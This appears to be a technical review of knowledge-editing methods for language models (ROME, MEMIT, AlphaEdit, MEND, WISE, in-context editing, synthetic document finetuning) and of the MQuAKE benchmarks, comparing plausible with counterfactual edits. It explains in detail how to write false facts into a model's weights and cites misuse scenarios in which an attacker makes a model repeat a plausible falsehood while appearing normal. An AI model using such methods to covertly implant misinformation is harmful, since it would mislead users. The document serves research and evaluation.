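# Plausible and counterfactual facts in knowledge editing: uptake and multi-step reasoning

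## What a knowledge edit is, and how truth and plausibility differ

Knowledge editing is a group of techniques for changing a large language model's output about a particular fact without retraining the model from scratch. A model's factual knowledge comes from its training text and goes out of date as prime ministers resign and companies move their headquarters. Retraining takes a lot of computation, so researchers have looked for more efficient ways to add individual new facts. Some methods alter selected weights of the network, some train it briefly on new text, and some leave the weights unchanged and put the new fact in the prompt.

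It is an open question whether models take up plausible new facts more readily than implausible ones and reason with them better, and whether a fact's truth makes any further difference. If models take up surprising facts less easily, then the updates most worth making, those the model would never have guessed, are also the most likely to fail.

The difference between truth and plausibility matters just as much for misuse. Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, introduced ROME, a method that rewrites one fact in a model's weights, and warned that people could use direct editing to add malicious misinformation. Mao, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *EditRisk-Bench*, built a benchmark for this risk. Their hypothetical attacker has an editing tool but no access to the original training data, and wants the model to repeat a falsehood while behaving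 normally on everything else. If a model's uptake of an edit depends mainly on whether the claim is plausible, rather than whether it is true, then its resistance to absurd claims offers little protection against plausible lies.

### Triples, edits and chains

Researchers in this field write a fact as a triple of subject, relation and object, $(s, r, o)$. *MQUAKE* (Zhong, Wu and colleagues, 2023), a benchmark that tests whether edited models can reason with their new facts, uses the triple (United Kingdom, head of government, Boris Johnson). To test whether a model has the fact, *MQUAKE* turns the subject and relation into a sentence with a gap, "The Prime Minister of the United Kingdom is __", and checks whether the model fills it with the object.

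An edit keeps the subject and relation and replaces the object with a new one, the target, written $o^*$:

(United Kingdom, head of government, Boris Johnson → Rishi Sunak)

"Who is married to the British prime minister?" is a two-hop question because answering it takes two facts. Before the edit, the chain runs from the United Kingdom to Boris Johnson, then to his wife, Carrie Johnson. After the edit, it should run from the United Kingdom to Rishi Sunak, then to his wife, Akshata Murty. The object of the first fact is the subject of the second, so changing the first fact changes which second fact is needed.

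The edit does not change the fact about Sunak's marriage, so the model must already have it from training and must use it without prompting when a question requires it. A model that names Sunak as prime minister but still gives Carrie Johnson as the prime minister's wife has learned the edited fact but not its consequences.

### Two properties that are easy to confuse

A claim is true if it matches the world, and plausible if it fits with everything else the model has learned. People confuse the two because true claims are often plausible and false ones implausible, but a claim can also be true and implausible, or false and plausible.

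| | Plausible | Implausible or surprising |
|---|---|---|
| **True** | Rishi Sunak holds the office that Boris Johnson held (a routine change of office) | The Assad government in Syria has fallen |
| **False** | The golfer Dustin Johnson turned down a move to LIV Golf in 2022 | A cat is a kind of plant |

The golf example comes from *Believe It or Not* (Slocum, Minder and colleagues, 2025), a study of how far implanted facts behave like ordinary knowledge. Johnson joined LIV, a breakaway tour, so the claim that he stayed away is false. It is still plausible because other leading players did stay away, and it conflicts only with specific news reports, not with general knowledge about the world.

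The example about cats comes from Ge, Rudzicz and Zhu (2024), *How Well Can Knowledge Edit Methods Edit Perplexing Knowledge?*, which compares it with a milder falsehood, that a British Shorthair (a breed of cat) is a kind of dog. Both claims are false, but the Shorthair claim swaps one familiar animal for another, while the first claim puts cats outside the animal kingdom, which conflicts with everything else the model has learned about them.

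The Syrian case is the most useful of the four because the false claim looked more plausible than the true one. Slocum and colleagues chose newsworthy events from after their model's training cutoff and implanted the claim that they had not happened. They point out that such events tended to be surprising, which made the denials look more plausible even before any editing. The unedited model, a version of Meta's Llama 3, already leaned towards the false versions.

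A claim is therefore plausible only relative to a model and its training text. For a model trained on 2025 news, the end of the Assad government is an established fact. Whether a claim is true also depends on the date. The Sunak edit was true when Zhong and colleagues took it from two copies of the Wikidata database, dated April 2021 and April 2023, but it is no longer true. *Towards a Principled Evaluation of Knowledge Editors* (Pohl, Ploner and Akbik, 2025) uses the replacement of Sunak by Keir Starmer as its example.

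Plausibility also comes in degrees, which the table does not show. Another false claim in *Believe It or Not*, that Roman concrete heals itself by absorbing methane from the air, sounds reasonable to people who don't know chemistry. The claim that gravity follows an inverse cube law looks wrong at first glance. Researchers usually measure plausibility by the probability that the unedited model assigns to the new fact.

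A language model learns about the world only through its training text, so the truth of a new fact can affect an edit only through that text. The fact may already have appeared there, a problem known as contamination. Zhong and colleagues left Vicuna-7B, one of their two models, out of their test on real updates for this reason. The fact may also fit with the rest of the training text. For example, text from before Sunak became prime minister already described him as a senior minister. But fitting with the training text is more or less what plausibility means. Once contamination is ruled out, truth seems unlikely to make much separate difference, though only experiments can settle whether it makes any.

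### "Counterfactual" refers to truth alone

In this literature, a counterfactual edit is one whose new fact is false. The term applies whether or not that fact sounds plausible, and the standard test sets vary a good deal in how plausible their facts sound.

Earlier tests of knowledge editing often used new facts that the model already rated as likely, which made editing look easier than it was. To make their test harder, Meng and colleagues built the CounterFact dataset from false statements that initially score low compared with the correct ones. One example says that the physicist Pierre Curie works in medicine.

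For the counterfactual half of MQuAKE, Zhong and colleagues drew each replacement from all the objects that can go with the relation, without selecting for difficulty in this way. Anything with a creator can therefore be given any other creator. In one item, James Watt, the eighteenth-century engineer, becomes the creator of the film *WALL-E*, and the headquarters of the University of Glasgow moves to Beijing. But the dataset also includes an edit that makes the American network ABC, instead of HBO, the broadcaster of the series *True Detective*. *K-Edit* (2025), which proposes an editing method and tests it on MQuAKE, describes this edit as unreal but plausible, which seems right.

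A set of counterfactual edits may therefore include edits from both cells of the table's bottom row, while a set of temporal edits, which record changes that really happened, will mostly be in the top left cell. If a model does better on the temporal set, we cannot tell from that comparison alone whether the edits' truth or their plausibility explains the advantage.

### What the scores measure

Five measures recur in the experiments. Applied to the prime minister edit, they come to this:

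| Measure | Question to the edited model | Counts as a pass |
|---|---|---|
| Edit success | Who is the British prime minister? | Rishi Sunak |
| Portability | Which office does Rishi Sunak hold? | Prime minister |
| Locality | Who is the president of France? | The same answer as before the edit |
| Instance-wise accuracy | Who is the British prime minister? Separately: who is Rishi Sunak married to? | Both answers right |
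| Multi-hop accuracy | Who is married to the British prime minister? | Akshata Murty |

Definitions vary between papers, sometimes enough to mislead. Edit success is also called reliability, efficacy and, in multi-hop tests, edit-wise success. Yao, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Editing Large Language Models*, define it as the share of edits for which the model's most probable answer to the edited question is the target. They score rephrased questions separately, as "generalization", whereas Mao and colleagues count paraphrases as part of edit success.

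Definitions of portability vary most. Yao and colleagues introduced it to test whether an edit carries over to related content. They use an alias for the subject, reverse the relation (as in the table), or ask a question one reasoning step away. In a typical one-step case from the survey *Knowledge Editing for Large Language Models* (2023), the model's answer for who is president of the United States is edited, and the model is then asked which party the president belongs to. *EAMET* (2025), a more recent editing method, reports a single portability figure covering aliases, reasoning questions and other logical consequences. Mao and colleagues use the word more narrowly, for semantically related questions, such as those that call the subject by another name.

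The choice of test can reverse which editing method scores higher. In Yao and colleagues' tests on GPT-J, a six-billion-parameter model, T-Patcher, which adds a neuron for each correction, scored 96.7% on questions that used aliases and 3.1% on questions one step away from the edited fact. ROME scored 37.4% and 50.9%. The one-step score is the relevant one for reasoning. Reversal is a separate problem because ROME's edits work in only one direction. Meng and colleagues note that changing a model's output about the Space Needle does not change its output about Seattle's landmark.

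Locality tests detect edits that pass the other tests by simply making the model repeat the new object everywhere. Yao and colleagues measure how often answers to unrelated questions stay the same. Meng and colleagues use a harder test, with questions about closely related subjects for which the old object is still correct. When they changed Pierre Curie's field to medicine, two older editing methods also made the model describe Robert Millikan, another physicist, as a medical scientist. Plain fine-tuning of GPT-J on CounterFact reached an edit success of 100%, but the model then answered only about 10% of the questions about closely related subjects correctly.

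Instance-wise accuracy deals with the separate links of a chain. For Zhong and colleagues a multi-hop question passes only if the model recalls every single fact behind it, edited and unedited alike:

$$\mathbb{1}\Big[\bigwedge_{(s,r,o)\in C^*} f^*(t_r(s)) = o\Big]$$

Here $C^*$ is the chain of facts after the edit, $f^*$ is the edited model, and $t_r(s)$ is the question about subject $s$ and relation $r$. Mao and colleagues use the same name for the average accuracy over the individual facts. A model that recalls two facts out of three scores 0 on the strict definition and 67% on the averaged one, so figures from the two papers are not directly comparable.

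Multi-hop accuracy is the share of chained questions that the model answers as the edited facts imply. MQuAKE phrases each question three ways and gives credit if the model gets any of them right, even if its intermediate answers are wrong. *PokeMQA* (2023) therefore adds hop-wise accuracy, which requires every intermediate answer to match the correct chain. When Mao and colleagues supplied new facts to GPT-4 in the prompt, it scored 29.2% on multi-hop accuracy but only 22.9% on hop-wise accuracy.

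### More probable, or actually stated

All of these measures depend on what counts as "giving" an answer. For CounterFact, Meng and colleagues count an edit as a success when the new object has become more probable than the old one:

$$P(o^*) > P(o)$$

Suppose that after an edit the model gives Sunak a probability of 3%, Johnson 2%, and some third politician 40%. The edit passes because Sunak scores higher than Johnson, although the model would name neither man when generating text freely. To state the new fact, a model has to rank it above every other continuation, but the test compares it only with the old one. Some facts pass this test without any editing. Meng and colleagues picked CounterFact's false targets for their low starting scores, yet the unedited GPT-2 XL already gave the false object a higher probability than the true one in 22.2% of cases.

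Pohl and colleagues scored the same edited models in several ways to measure how much the choice of test matters. On CounterFact with GPT-J, the editing method MEMIT, which extends ROME to many facts at once, scored 86.6% when they compared probabilities and 46.2% when they looked for the new object in text the model generated. The unedited model scored 61.4% on the first test and 20.0% on the second. These baselines are high presumably because CounterFact includes questions about neighbouring facts, which an edit should leave unchanged. MEMIT ranked first of four methods when they compared probabilities, but third when they used generated text.

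Teacher forcing resembles generation but is a much easier test. In ordinary generation, each word the model produces becomes part of the input for the next. *Are We Evaluating the Edit Locality of LLM Model Editing Properly?* (2026) explains that under teacher forcing, the evaluator supplies the correct answer along with the question and reads the model's prediction at every position in one pass. If the target is "Rishi Sunak" and each name counts as one unit, a model about to write "Boris" gets the first name wrong. It then receives "Rishi" anyway, and almost any model will continue that with "Sunak". The model gets half the credit, even though it would not have generated "Rishi Sunak" on its own.

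Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Mirage of Model Editing*, found that this practice, together with cutting off the output at the length of the correct answer, accounts for much of the field's reported success. Earlier work reported edit success of about 96%. When Llama-2-7b-chat wrote its own answers to a new set of everyday questions and a second language model judged them, six editing methods averaged 38.5%. Changing only the way of testing lowered the average on CounterFact, across three models, from 96.5% to 55.7%, so the new questions were not the main cause of the drop.

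Tests that use free generation can also give wrong results. Pohl and colleagues describe an edit meant to place the Italian statesman Alcide De Gasperi's work in Rome. The model wrote about his career in parliament, then added that he was born in Rome. The automatic check looked only for the word "Rome", so it recorded a success. Still, generated text is closer to what a user would see, so it deserves more weight where the two kinds of test disagree.

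Before an edit, a model often gives a plausible target almost as much probability as the old object, and sometimes more, so a small change is enough to make the target the more probable of the two. Part of any advantage that plausible facts show on a test comparing these probabilities may therefore have existed before the edit. Readers can check for this if a study reports the unedited model's score, as Mao and colleagues do for most of their tests.

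They conclude from their own comparisons that how well an injected fact takes hold depends on its plausibility as well as its correctness. If they are right, then among equally false facts, the plausible ones should be easier to inject and should persist through more steps of reasoning.

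## How editing methods install a new fact

A plausible target starts with a higher probability than a counterfactual one, but how much this helps depends on the editing method. Some methods keep adjusting the model until the target is likely, however unlikely it was at first. Others make a single adjustment. Still others put the new fact in the prompt, where it competes with what the model learned in training.

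Log-odds give a convenient measure of how far a target has to rise. For a probability $p$, the log-odds are $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$. A language model computes a score for every possible next word and turns the scores into probabilities. Raising one word's score by one unit, with the others fixed, raises its log-odds by exactly one. Suppose an editor wants the target to reach a probability of 90%, which is 2.2 in log-odds:

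| Probability before the edit | Log-odds before the edit | Shift needed to reach 90% |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | −2.9 | 5.1 |
| One in a thousand | −6.9 | 9.1 |
| One in a million | −13.8 | 16.0 |

In these illustrative figures, a target that starts at one in a million is about three times as far from 90% as one that starts at 5%.

### ROME: one fact in one layer

A transformer, the type of network behind current language models, represents each token of text (a word or part of a word) as a vector, which it updates layer by layer. In each layer, an attention part moves information between tokens, and a feed-forward part transforms each token's vector separately.

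To find out which part of GPT-2 XL supplies facts, Meng and colleagues gave it prompts such as "The Space Needle is in downtown" and added random noise to the vectors for "Space Needle", which tended to make the model lose the answer. They then restored one internal state at a time to its original value and measured how far the probability of "Seattle" recovered. Over 1,000 facts, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring a single state in layer 15, at the last token of the subject's name, brought back 8.7 points. At that token, restoring feed-forward outputs over a run of layers brought back up to 6.6 points, while restoring attention outputs brought back only 1.6.

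ROME therefore edits a feed-forward layer in the middle of the network. It treats the layer's second weight matrix, $W$, as a store of keys and values. The key vector $k$ identifies the subject, and the value vector $v = Wk$ encodes what the model has learned about that subject. Editing the model so that it places the Space Needle in Paris takes three steps.

ROME first computes the key, $k_*$. It runs the model on the subject's name preceded by each of several random snippets of text, then averages the vectors that enter $W$ at the name's last token.

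Second, it searches for a value $v_*$ that makes the model answer "Paris". The search uses gradient descent, which improves a candidate vector $z$ in small steps, to minimise

$$\mathcal{L}(z) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} -\log P_z\left[o^* \mid x_j + p\right] + D_{\mathrm{KL}}\left(P_z[\,\cdot \mid p'\,]\,\|\,P[\,\cdot \mid p'\,]\right)$$

$P_z$ denotes the model's probabilities when $z$ replaces the layer's output at the last token of the subject, and $P$ denotes its ordinary probabilities. The target is $o^*$, the prompt about the fact is $p$, and the $x_j$ are $N$ random snippets placed before $p$. The first term falls as the target becomes more likely. The second term measures how much $z$ changes the model's continuations of a neutral prompt $p'$, "Space Needle is a". It discourages values of $z$ that would make the model describe the tower as something else.

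Third, ROME changes the weights so that the key retrieves the new value:

$$\hat{W} = W + \Lambda\,(C^{-1}k_*)^T, \qquad \Lambda = \frac{v_* - Wk_*}{(C^{-1}k_*)^T k_*}$$

$\hat{W}$ is the edited matrix. $C$, estimated from a sample of Wikipedia, summarises which keys occur in ordinary text and is used to disturb existing entries as little as possible. The residual, $v_* - Wk_*$, is the gap between the new value and the old one. Multiplying $\hat{W}$ by $k_*$ gives exactly $v_*$. The change is "rank-one" because it is the product of a column vector and a row vector. The whole edit takes about two seconds on GPT-2 XL.

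The target's prior probability matters in the second step, where the first term of the loss starts at 3.0 for a target with a probability of 5% and at 13.8 for a one-in-a-million target. The search ends when the loss reaches 0.05 or after 20 steps. Since neither term can be negative, a loss of 0.05 means that the target has reached an average probability of at least 95%. The slope of $-\log p$ with respect to the target's score is $p - 1$, which is −0.95 at 5% and almost exactly −1 at one in a million, so a low starting probability does not weaken this gradient. However, the implausible target starts with a higher loss and may reach the 20-step limit before its loss falls to 0.05.

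Plausibility may also affect the damage an edit does to other facts. According to the formula, the layer's output for any other key $k$ changes by

$$(v_* - Wk_*)\;\frac{k_*^T C^{-1} k}{k_*^T C^{-1} k_*}$$

An edit also shifts the values for other keys by a fraction of the residual, the difference between the new value and the old one. This fraction is larger for keys that resemble the edited one. If an implausible target needs a value further from the old one, the values for similar subjects will therefore move further too. *ManiEdit* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) proves that the smallest possible disturbance to a layer is proportional to the square of the residual. However, a large change in log-odds does not necessarily require a large change in the value vector, so experiments are needed to show whether implausible edits do more damage.

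Shi, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Joint Knowledge Editing for Information Enrichment and Probability Promotion*, looked at where in the network the old answer outranks the target. They ran 10,000 prompts through LLaMA-7B and calculated, layer by layer, how highly the model would rank each answer if it stopped there. In the low layers, the old answer rose in the ranking at the subject's last token while the target hardly moved. In the middle layers both rose, apparently because attention picks out every candidate that fits the relation. In the higher layers, the old answer rose again and the target fell. The usual editing methods change only the lower layers, so Shi and colleagues built JEEP, which edits the higher layers as well. They averaged over all targets, so their results cannot show whether plausible targets fall less.

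### MEMIT and AlphaEdit: many facts in several layers

ROME performs worse when users apply it repeatedly. *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues, 2022) presents MEMIT, a method designed to insert thousands of facts together. MEMIT spreads the change over a range of layers (3 to 8 in GPT-J).

For each fact, MEMIT first searches for a vector at the top of the range, layer 8, that would make the model produce the target. This resembles ROME's search for a value. MEMIT then works upwards from layer 3. The first layer supplies a sixth of the gap between the current vector and the desired one, the next a fifth of what remains, and so on until layer 8 supplies the rest. After changing each layer it recomputes the vectors above, because every change affects the layers that follow. Within a layer, the change to the weights is

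$$\Delta = R K_1^T \left(C_0 + K_1 K_1^T\right)^{-1}$$

The columns of $K_1$ are the keys of all the new facts, and the columns of $R$ are their residuals. $C_0$ corresponds to ROME's $C$. It represents the keys already in use, multiplied by a number $\lambda$ that sets how strongly MEMIT protects old facts when it adds new ones.

ROME makes the edited layer output the new value exactly, whereas MEMIT balances fitting new facts against preserving old ones. For a single edit in one layer, MEMIT's update closes a fraction $\frac{a}{1+a}$ of the gap between the layer's current output and the target value, where $a = k^T C_0^{-1} k$. This fraction depends on the subject's key, not the target, so the remaining gap is proportional to the change the target needs. Spreading the edit over six layers reduces the remaining gap because later layers correct for the error left by earlier ones.

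Repeated editing creates another difficulty, because small disturbances to other facts accumulate. Fang, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *AlphaEdit*, tackle it by restricting edits to directions that existing knowledge hardly uses. They collect the keys of 100,000 facts from Wikipedia in a matrix $K_0$ and find the directions in which these keys have almost no component. From those directions they build a projection matrix $P$, which removes every other part of the weight change. Ideally $\Delta P K_0 = 0$, so the edited layer gives the same output as before for every protected key. The change becomes

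$$\Delta_{\text{AlphaEdit}} = R K_1^T P\left(K_p K_p^T P + K_1 K_1^T P + I\right)^{-1}$$

Here $K_p$ contains the keys of earlier edits, which the method also protects, and $I$ is the identity matrix, which keeps the change small. After 2,000 edits to Llama 3 in successive batches, the new CounterFact object was more probable than the old one in 98.9% of cases with AlphaEdit and 65.7% with MEMIT. AlphaEdit uses the same residuals as MEMIT, so a target's prior probability affects both methods at the same step, the search for a vector that produces the target.

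### MEND: a network trained to make edits

In *Fast Model Editing at Scale*, Mitchell, Lin and colleagues (2021) present MEND, which trains small auxiliary networks to turn an ordinary fine-tuning step into a more targeted edit, instead of running a new search for each fact. Ordinary fine-tuning computes a gradient, which gives the direction to change each weight to make the target more likely. A step on one example tends to overfit, so the model learns the exact sentence but misses rephrasings of it, and its answers to unrelated questions change.

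The gradient for a large weight matrix has too many entries for a small network to process directly. For a single token, though, it is the product of two vectors: $u$, the input to the layer, and $\delta$, the error signal that comes back from the output. The editor network takes these two vectors and returns adjusted versions, $\tilde{u}$ and $\tilde{\delta}$, and the new weights are

$$\tilde{W} = W - \alpha\,\tilde{\delta}\,\tilde{u}^T$$

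with a learned step size $\alpha$. For a text of several tokens, MEND adds up the products. Mitchell and colleagues train the editor on many sample edits, rewarding it when the edited model answers a rephrased question correctly and penalising it when answers to an unrelated question change.

Once trained, the editor makes each edit in a single step, without checking whether the target has become likely. As with ROME, the push on the target's score before the edit is almost the same whether the target's probability is 5% or one in a million. A step of the same size therefore brings a plausible target much closer to being likely, unless the editor has learned to take bigger steps for implausible ones. This should make MEND more sensitive to plausibility than ROME, and figures from Meng and colleagues fit this expectation. On CounterFact's improbable targets, a version of MEND trained on other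 text made the new object more probable than the old one in 99.1% of cases, with an average lead of 70.9 percentage points, compared with 97.9 for ROME. When they trained MEND on CounterFact itself, its lead rose to 99.2 points, so an editor can learn to handle improbable targets if it is trained on them.

### WISE: a second copy of a layer

*WISE* (2024) leaves the model's original weights unchanged and writes all new facts into a copy of one feed-forward layer, called the side memory. A routing component uses the layer's activations to classify each question as concerning an edited fact or not, and sends it through the side memory or the original layer accordingly. To stop edits from overwriting one another, WISE stores them in several randomly chosen subsets of the side memory's weights and merges the subsets afterwards.

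WISE stores a new fact by training a copy of a layer, and it leaves the original layer intact, as prompting would. Mao and colleagues class it as an in-context method in EditRisk-Bench, but that label doesn't fit the design in WISE's own paper, where the fact is in trained parameters and the prompt contains only the question. The target's prior probability matters during training, which has to raise that probability from its starting value. After that, success depends on the routing, since a question sent through the original layer will get the old answer.

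### IKE and MeLLo: facts supplied as text

In-context knowledge editing (IKE) states the new fact in the prompt and leaves the model's weights unchanged. The prompt also includes worked examples. Some repeat a new fact when a question asks for it directly, some apply it to a rephrased question, and some keep the old answer because the question is about something else. The actual question comes at the end of the prompt.

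The model then has two sources for its answer. If the prompt states that the Space Needle is in Paris, attention can copy "Paris" from the prompt, while the unedited feed-forward layers still supply "Seattle" whenever the Space Needle is mentioned. The answer depends on which contributes more to the final scores. As a rough illustration, suppose a statement in the prompt adds 10 to the target's log-odds. A target that started at 5% would then reach 99.9%, but one that started at one in a million would reach only about 2%. Real models may not add evidence this simply, and worked examples or instructions to trust the prompt can make the effect much stronger. Still, IKE has no step that continues until the target becomes the most likely answer, so a strongly stored fact can outweigh an improbable statement. The old fact also stays in the weights and can reappear wherever a longer answer does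 not refer back to the prompt.

Zhong and colleagues designed MeLLo alongside MQuAKE for questions that need several facts. It keeps the edits as sentences in an external store and has the model work through a question in stages. For "Who is married to the British prime minister?", the steps are:

1. The model writes a first sub-question, "Who is the British prime minister?", and a tentative answer from memory, Boris Johnson.
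2. A retrieval program finds the stored edit closest in wording to the sub-question: the British prime minister is Rishi Sunak.
3. The model checks whether this sentence contradicts its tentative answer. It does, so the model replaces Johnson with Sunak.
4. The model writes the next sub-question, "Who is Rishi Sunak married to?", and answers Akshata Murty. The closest stored edit doesn't contradict this, so the answer stands.

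Plausibility should have little effect on the retrieval, which compares wording. It can affect the check, because the model has to use a stored sentence instead of its own answer. MeLLo has the model make that choice explicitly, one fact at a time, so it has fewer chances to revert to the old fact unnoticed.

Text-based methods are easy to apply to a few facts. Shi and colleagues argue that methods that don't change the weights need more resources and become less effective as the number of edits grows.

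### Synthetic document finetuning

Synthetic document finetuning (SDF), the main method in Slocum and colleagues' study of implanted facts, imitates a model's original training, in which it learns facts by predicting text. A language model receives a description of a world in which the new fact is true and writes many documents from that world, such as news reports, textbook passages and forum posts. Developers then train the target model to predict these documents.

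Besides repeating the claim, the documents can give reasons for it, describe its consequences and mention it in passing, so the training also changes some of the beliefs that made the claim implausible. A single rank-one edit provides no such context. The claim's prior probability matters because the model can get better at predicting the documents either by learning that the claim is true or by learning that documents of this type contain it. The more the claim conflicts with everything else the model has learned, the less the model gains from treating it as true in general. Slocum and colleagues tested how far this limits SDF, using facts with different levels of plausibility.

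### Why direct questions show little difference

A method that adjusts the model until it produces the target will pass almost any test that prompts for the target directly. If one fact starts at a probability of 5% and another at one in a million, and ROME raises both to 95%, both edits count as successes. Edit success is then close to 100% for plausible and implausible facts alike, and this ceiling effect hides any difference between them.

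The published scores are as high as this reasoning predicts. On CounterFact, ROME made the new object more probable than the old one in 100.0% of cases with GPT-2 XL and 99.9% with GPT-J, even though the new objects started with low scores. When Gupta, Rao and Anumanchipalli (2024) applied edits one after another to the same model in *Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting*, ROME's edit success stayed at 100% until the model suddenly lost its earlier edits and abilities.

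*Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* reports that after 10,000 edits to GPT-J, its method, MEMIT, has success rates of 96.7% on zsRE, a set of true facts, and 98.9% on CounterFact, a set of false ones. We can't tell from these scores whether truth or plausibility affects editing, because both are close to 100% and the tests differ. The zsRE test requires the target to be the model's most probable answer, while the CounterFact test requires it only to be more probable than the old object.

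Differences between plausible and counterfactual edits are more likely to show in measures where scores are not already near their maximum. One such measure is how much more probable the new object is than the old one on rephrased questions. After ROME edited GPT-2 XL, the new object was more probable on 96.4% of these questions, but its average lead was 62.7 percentage points, compared with 97.9 on the original wording. Other such measures are damage to neighbouring facts and the number of edits a model can take before earlier ones fade. Multi-hop questions are an even harder test, because the search for the new value does not optimise their answers.

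### Edited models and the word "not"

In *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025) tested whether edited models take account of the whole question. One of their edits changed the native language of the French actress Danielle Darrieux to English. They asked the edited model to complete "The mother language of Danielle Darrieux is not". A model that had absorbed the new fact should continue with anything except "English".

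They also reversed the edit, training the model on "is not English" and then asking what her language is. They applied nine locate-and-edit methods, MEMIT and AlphaEdit among them, to Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, with 2,000 edits from each of four datasets, and counted how often the model produced the target exactly. MEMIT's results on Llama 3 are typical:

| Dataset | Edit "is", question "is" | Edit "is", question "is not" | Edit "is not", question "is not" | Edit "is not", question "is" |
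|---|---|---|---|---|
| CounterFact (multi-edit version) | 98.2% | 69.4% | 97.8% | 81.5% |
| zsRE | 95.5% | 87.0% | 94.8% | 83.5% |
| MQuAKE | 96.7% | 60.0% | 95.6% | 79.0% |
| WikiCounterfact | 77.5% | 6.2% | 73.7% | 43.6% |

A good edit would score low in the second and fourth columns of figures, where the edit and the question contradict each other. On CounterFact, after an ordinary edit, models edited with the nine methods gave the target in answer to 67% to 77% of negated questions. Liu and colleagues conclude that editing relies on a shortcut from the subject's name to the target and largely bypasses the meaning of the sentence.

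These methods make such a shortcut likely. They place the new value at the last token of the subject's name, "Darrieux". Language models process text from left to right, so the vector at that token is the same whether the next words are "is" or "is not". The edited layer therefore outputs the same value in both cases, and only the later layers, which most of these methods leave unchanged, can account for the negation.

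Liu and colleagues write that all nine methods collapse on all four datasets, but on WikiCounterfact the edited Llama 3 gave the target in response to only 4% to 8% of negated questions. An unedited model might also sometimes continue a sentence about a French speaker with "is not English", which is natural and true, and their main results include no unedited model for comparison. The results for reversed edits are harder to dismiss, because a model that has learned that Darrieux's language is *not* English should not answer "English" when asked what it is. On CounterFact, this kind of error occurred in 76% to 86% of cases.

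A further test asked the edited models to judge statements such as "The mother language of Danielle Darrieux is English" true or false. With Qwen2.5, MEMIT had an edit success of 93.4% on CounterFact, but the model's judgments matched the edit only 37.3% of the time. On zsRE the figures were 96.5% and 48.8%. All nine methods did better on this test with zsRE's true facts (46% to 55%) than with CounterFact's false ones (27% to 37%). This is consistent with plausibility mattering beyond the direct question, but the model may have already known some of the true facts, and the two datasets differ in other ways.

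High edit success means that the model now produces the target when prompted with the subject's name. It is weak evidence that the model treats the new fact as true, and the model may use two edits with the same score very differently.

### Which methods lead in 2026

No single method is best for every kind of edit, and rankings depend heavily on how researchers set up the older methods. For example, AlphaEdit had a large advantage over MEMIT on Llama 3, but when Liu and colleagues gave every method AlphaEdit's protection for earlier batches of edits, MEMIT produced the exact target in 98.2% of CounterFact cases and AlphaEdit in 95.6%. Much of the original gap may therefore come from that protection. MEMIT remains a standard point of reference, and *Generalizable Model Editing Could Be More Than Direct Generalization* (2026) uses it to represent locate-and-edit methods.

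ManiEdit has the strongest published results among the methods covered here for adding long passages of text one after another. It chooses which tokens to edit at by how distinctive their keys are, and it protects earlier edits and the directions that ordinary text uses most. *ManiEdit* compares methods after 500 successive edits using BERTScore, which rates how close a generated answer is in meaning to the intended one. On one benchmark with Llama 3, ManiEdit scored 76.2, MOSE (another 2026 method) 62.4, and MEMIT 2.0. With Qwen2.5, ManiEdit scored 76.6 and MOSE 75.1, but MOSE's edits had ruined the model's performance on three general language tasks, while ManiEdit's left it within one or two percentage points of the original.

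The developers ran these tests themselves, and MEMIT was built for single facts, so its low score on long passages is expected. The comparison omits IKE, MeLLo and SDF, and it averages results over each benchmark without sorting the edits by plausibility.

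## The MQuAKE test sets and their first results

MQuAKE is the most widely used test of multi-hop reasoning in edited models. It has a counterfactual set of false facts, MQuAKE-CF, and a temporal set of true ones, MQuAKE-T. The two share a format and a scoring system, but they differ in more than the truth of their facts, and those other differences could also affect the results. Some of the first results favored the false facts, and others favored the true ones.

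### Building the counterfactual half

Zhong and colleagues started from Wikidata, which stores facts as triples. They picked 37 common relations by hand, such as creator, employer and headquarters location. They kept only the most common fifth of entities, by links in Wikipedia, because language models recall facts about well-known things more reliably. They then drew chains of two, three or four facts from this smaller network. To keep the questions natural, they applied a few rules, such as excluding chains that looped back on themselves or used the same relation twice.

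They then dropped every chain with a fact that GPT-J could not recall, so its wrong answers after an edit can't be due to gaps in its original knowledge. The same isn't true of Vicuna-7B, their other model, which recalled every fact in the chain for only 61.0% of questions before any editing. Finally, they used ChatGPT to turn each chain into a question, in three different wordings.

Zhong and colleagues edited at least one fact in each chain, and sometimes all of them. They drew the replacements at random and kept the new chain only if it could continue from the new object, its final answer changed, and GPT-J could recall its unedited facts.

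The MQuAKE paper's example about the film *WALL-E* has two edits. The question is "In which city is the headquarters of the employer of WALL-E's creator located?"

| Link in the chain | Before the edits | After the edits |
|---|---|---|
| Creator of *WALL-E* | Andrew Stanton | James Watt (edited) |
| That person's employer | Pixar | University of Glasgow |
| That employer's headquarters | Emeryville | Beijing (edited) |

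The right answer changes from Emeryville to Beijing. The middle link, that Watt worked for the University of Glasgow, is true in both columns, and the model has to supply it from memory. Both edits are very odd. The first connects *WALL-E*, a computer-animated film from 2008, to Watt, who died in 1819, because his name was drawn at random, without regard to when he lived. The second moves a university named after its city to another continent.

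Other edits vary widely in how odd they are. *MQUAKE-REMASTERED* (Zhong, Lu and colleagues, 2025), a later audit by a separate team with a different Zhong as lead author, quotes several. In one, the Indian actor Kamal Haasan becomes an American citizen, which is false but easy to imagine. In another, Nintendo makes the Ford Mustang, and in a third, the official language of Helsinki is Black Speech, which J. R. R. Tolkien invented for his novels. One edit names Parag Agrawal as chief executive of Twitter, a post he held from November 2021 to October 2022, so the "counterfactual" label doesn't always mean that an edit is false.

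### Building the temporal half

For MQuAKE-T, Zhong and colleagues compared the April 2021 and April 2023 copies of Wikidata. Most of the differences did not reflect real events. For example, the database had reclassified the *Encyclopédie* from "encyclopedia" to "written work". They therefore chose by hand six relations, such as head of government, for which a difference most likely reflected a real change. The resulting edits are all changes of office. Each question contains only one edit, because two in the same question would not make sense.

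| Test set | Two hops | Three hops | Four hops | Total | Edits per question |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MQuAKE-CF, complete | 4,879 | 2,535 | 1,804 | 9,218 | 1 to 4 |
| MQuAKE-CF, subset used in the experiments | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 3,000 | 1 to 4 (average 2) |
| MQuAKE-T | 1,421 | 445 | 2 | 1,868 | 1 |

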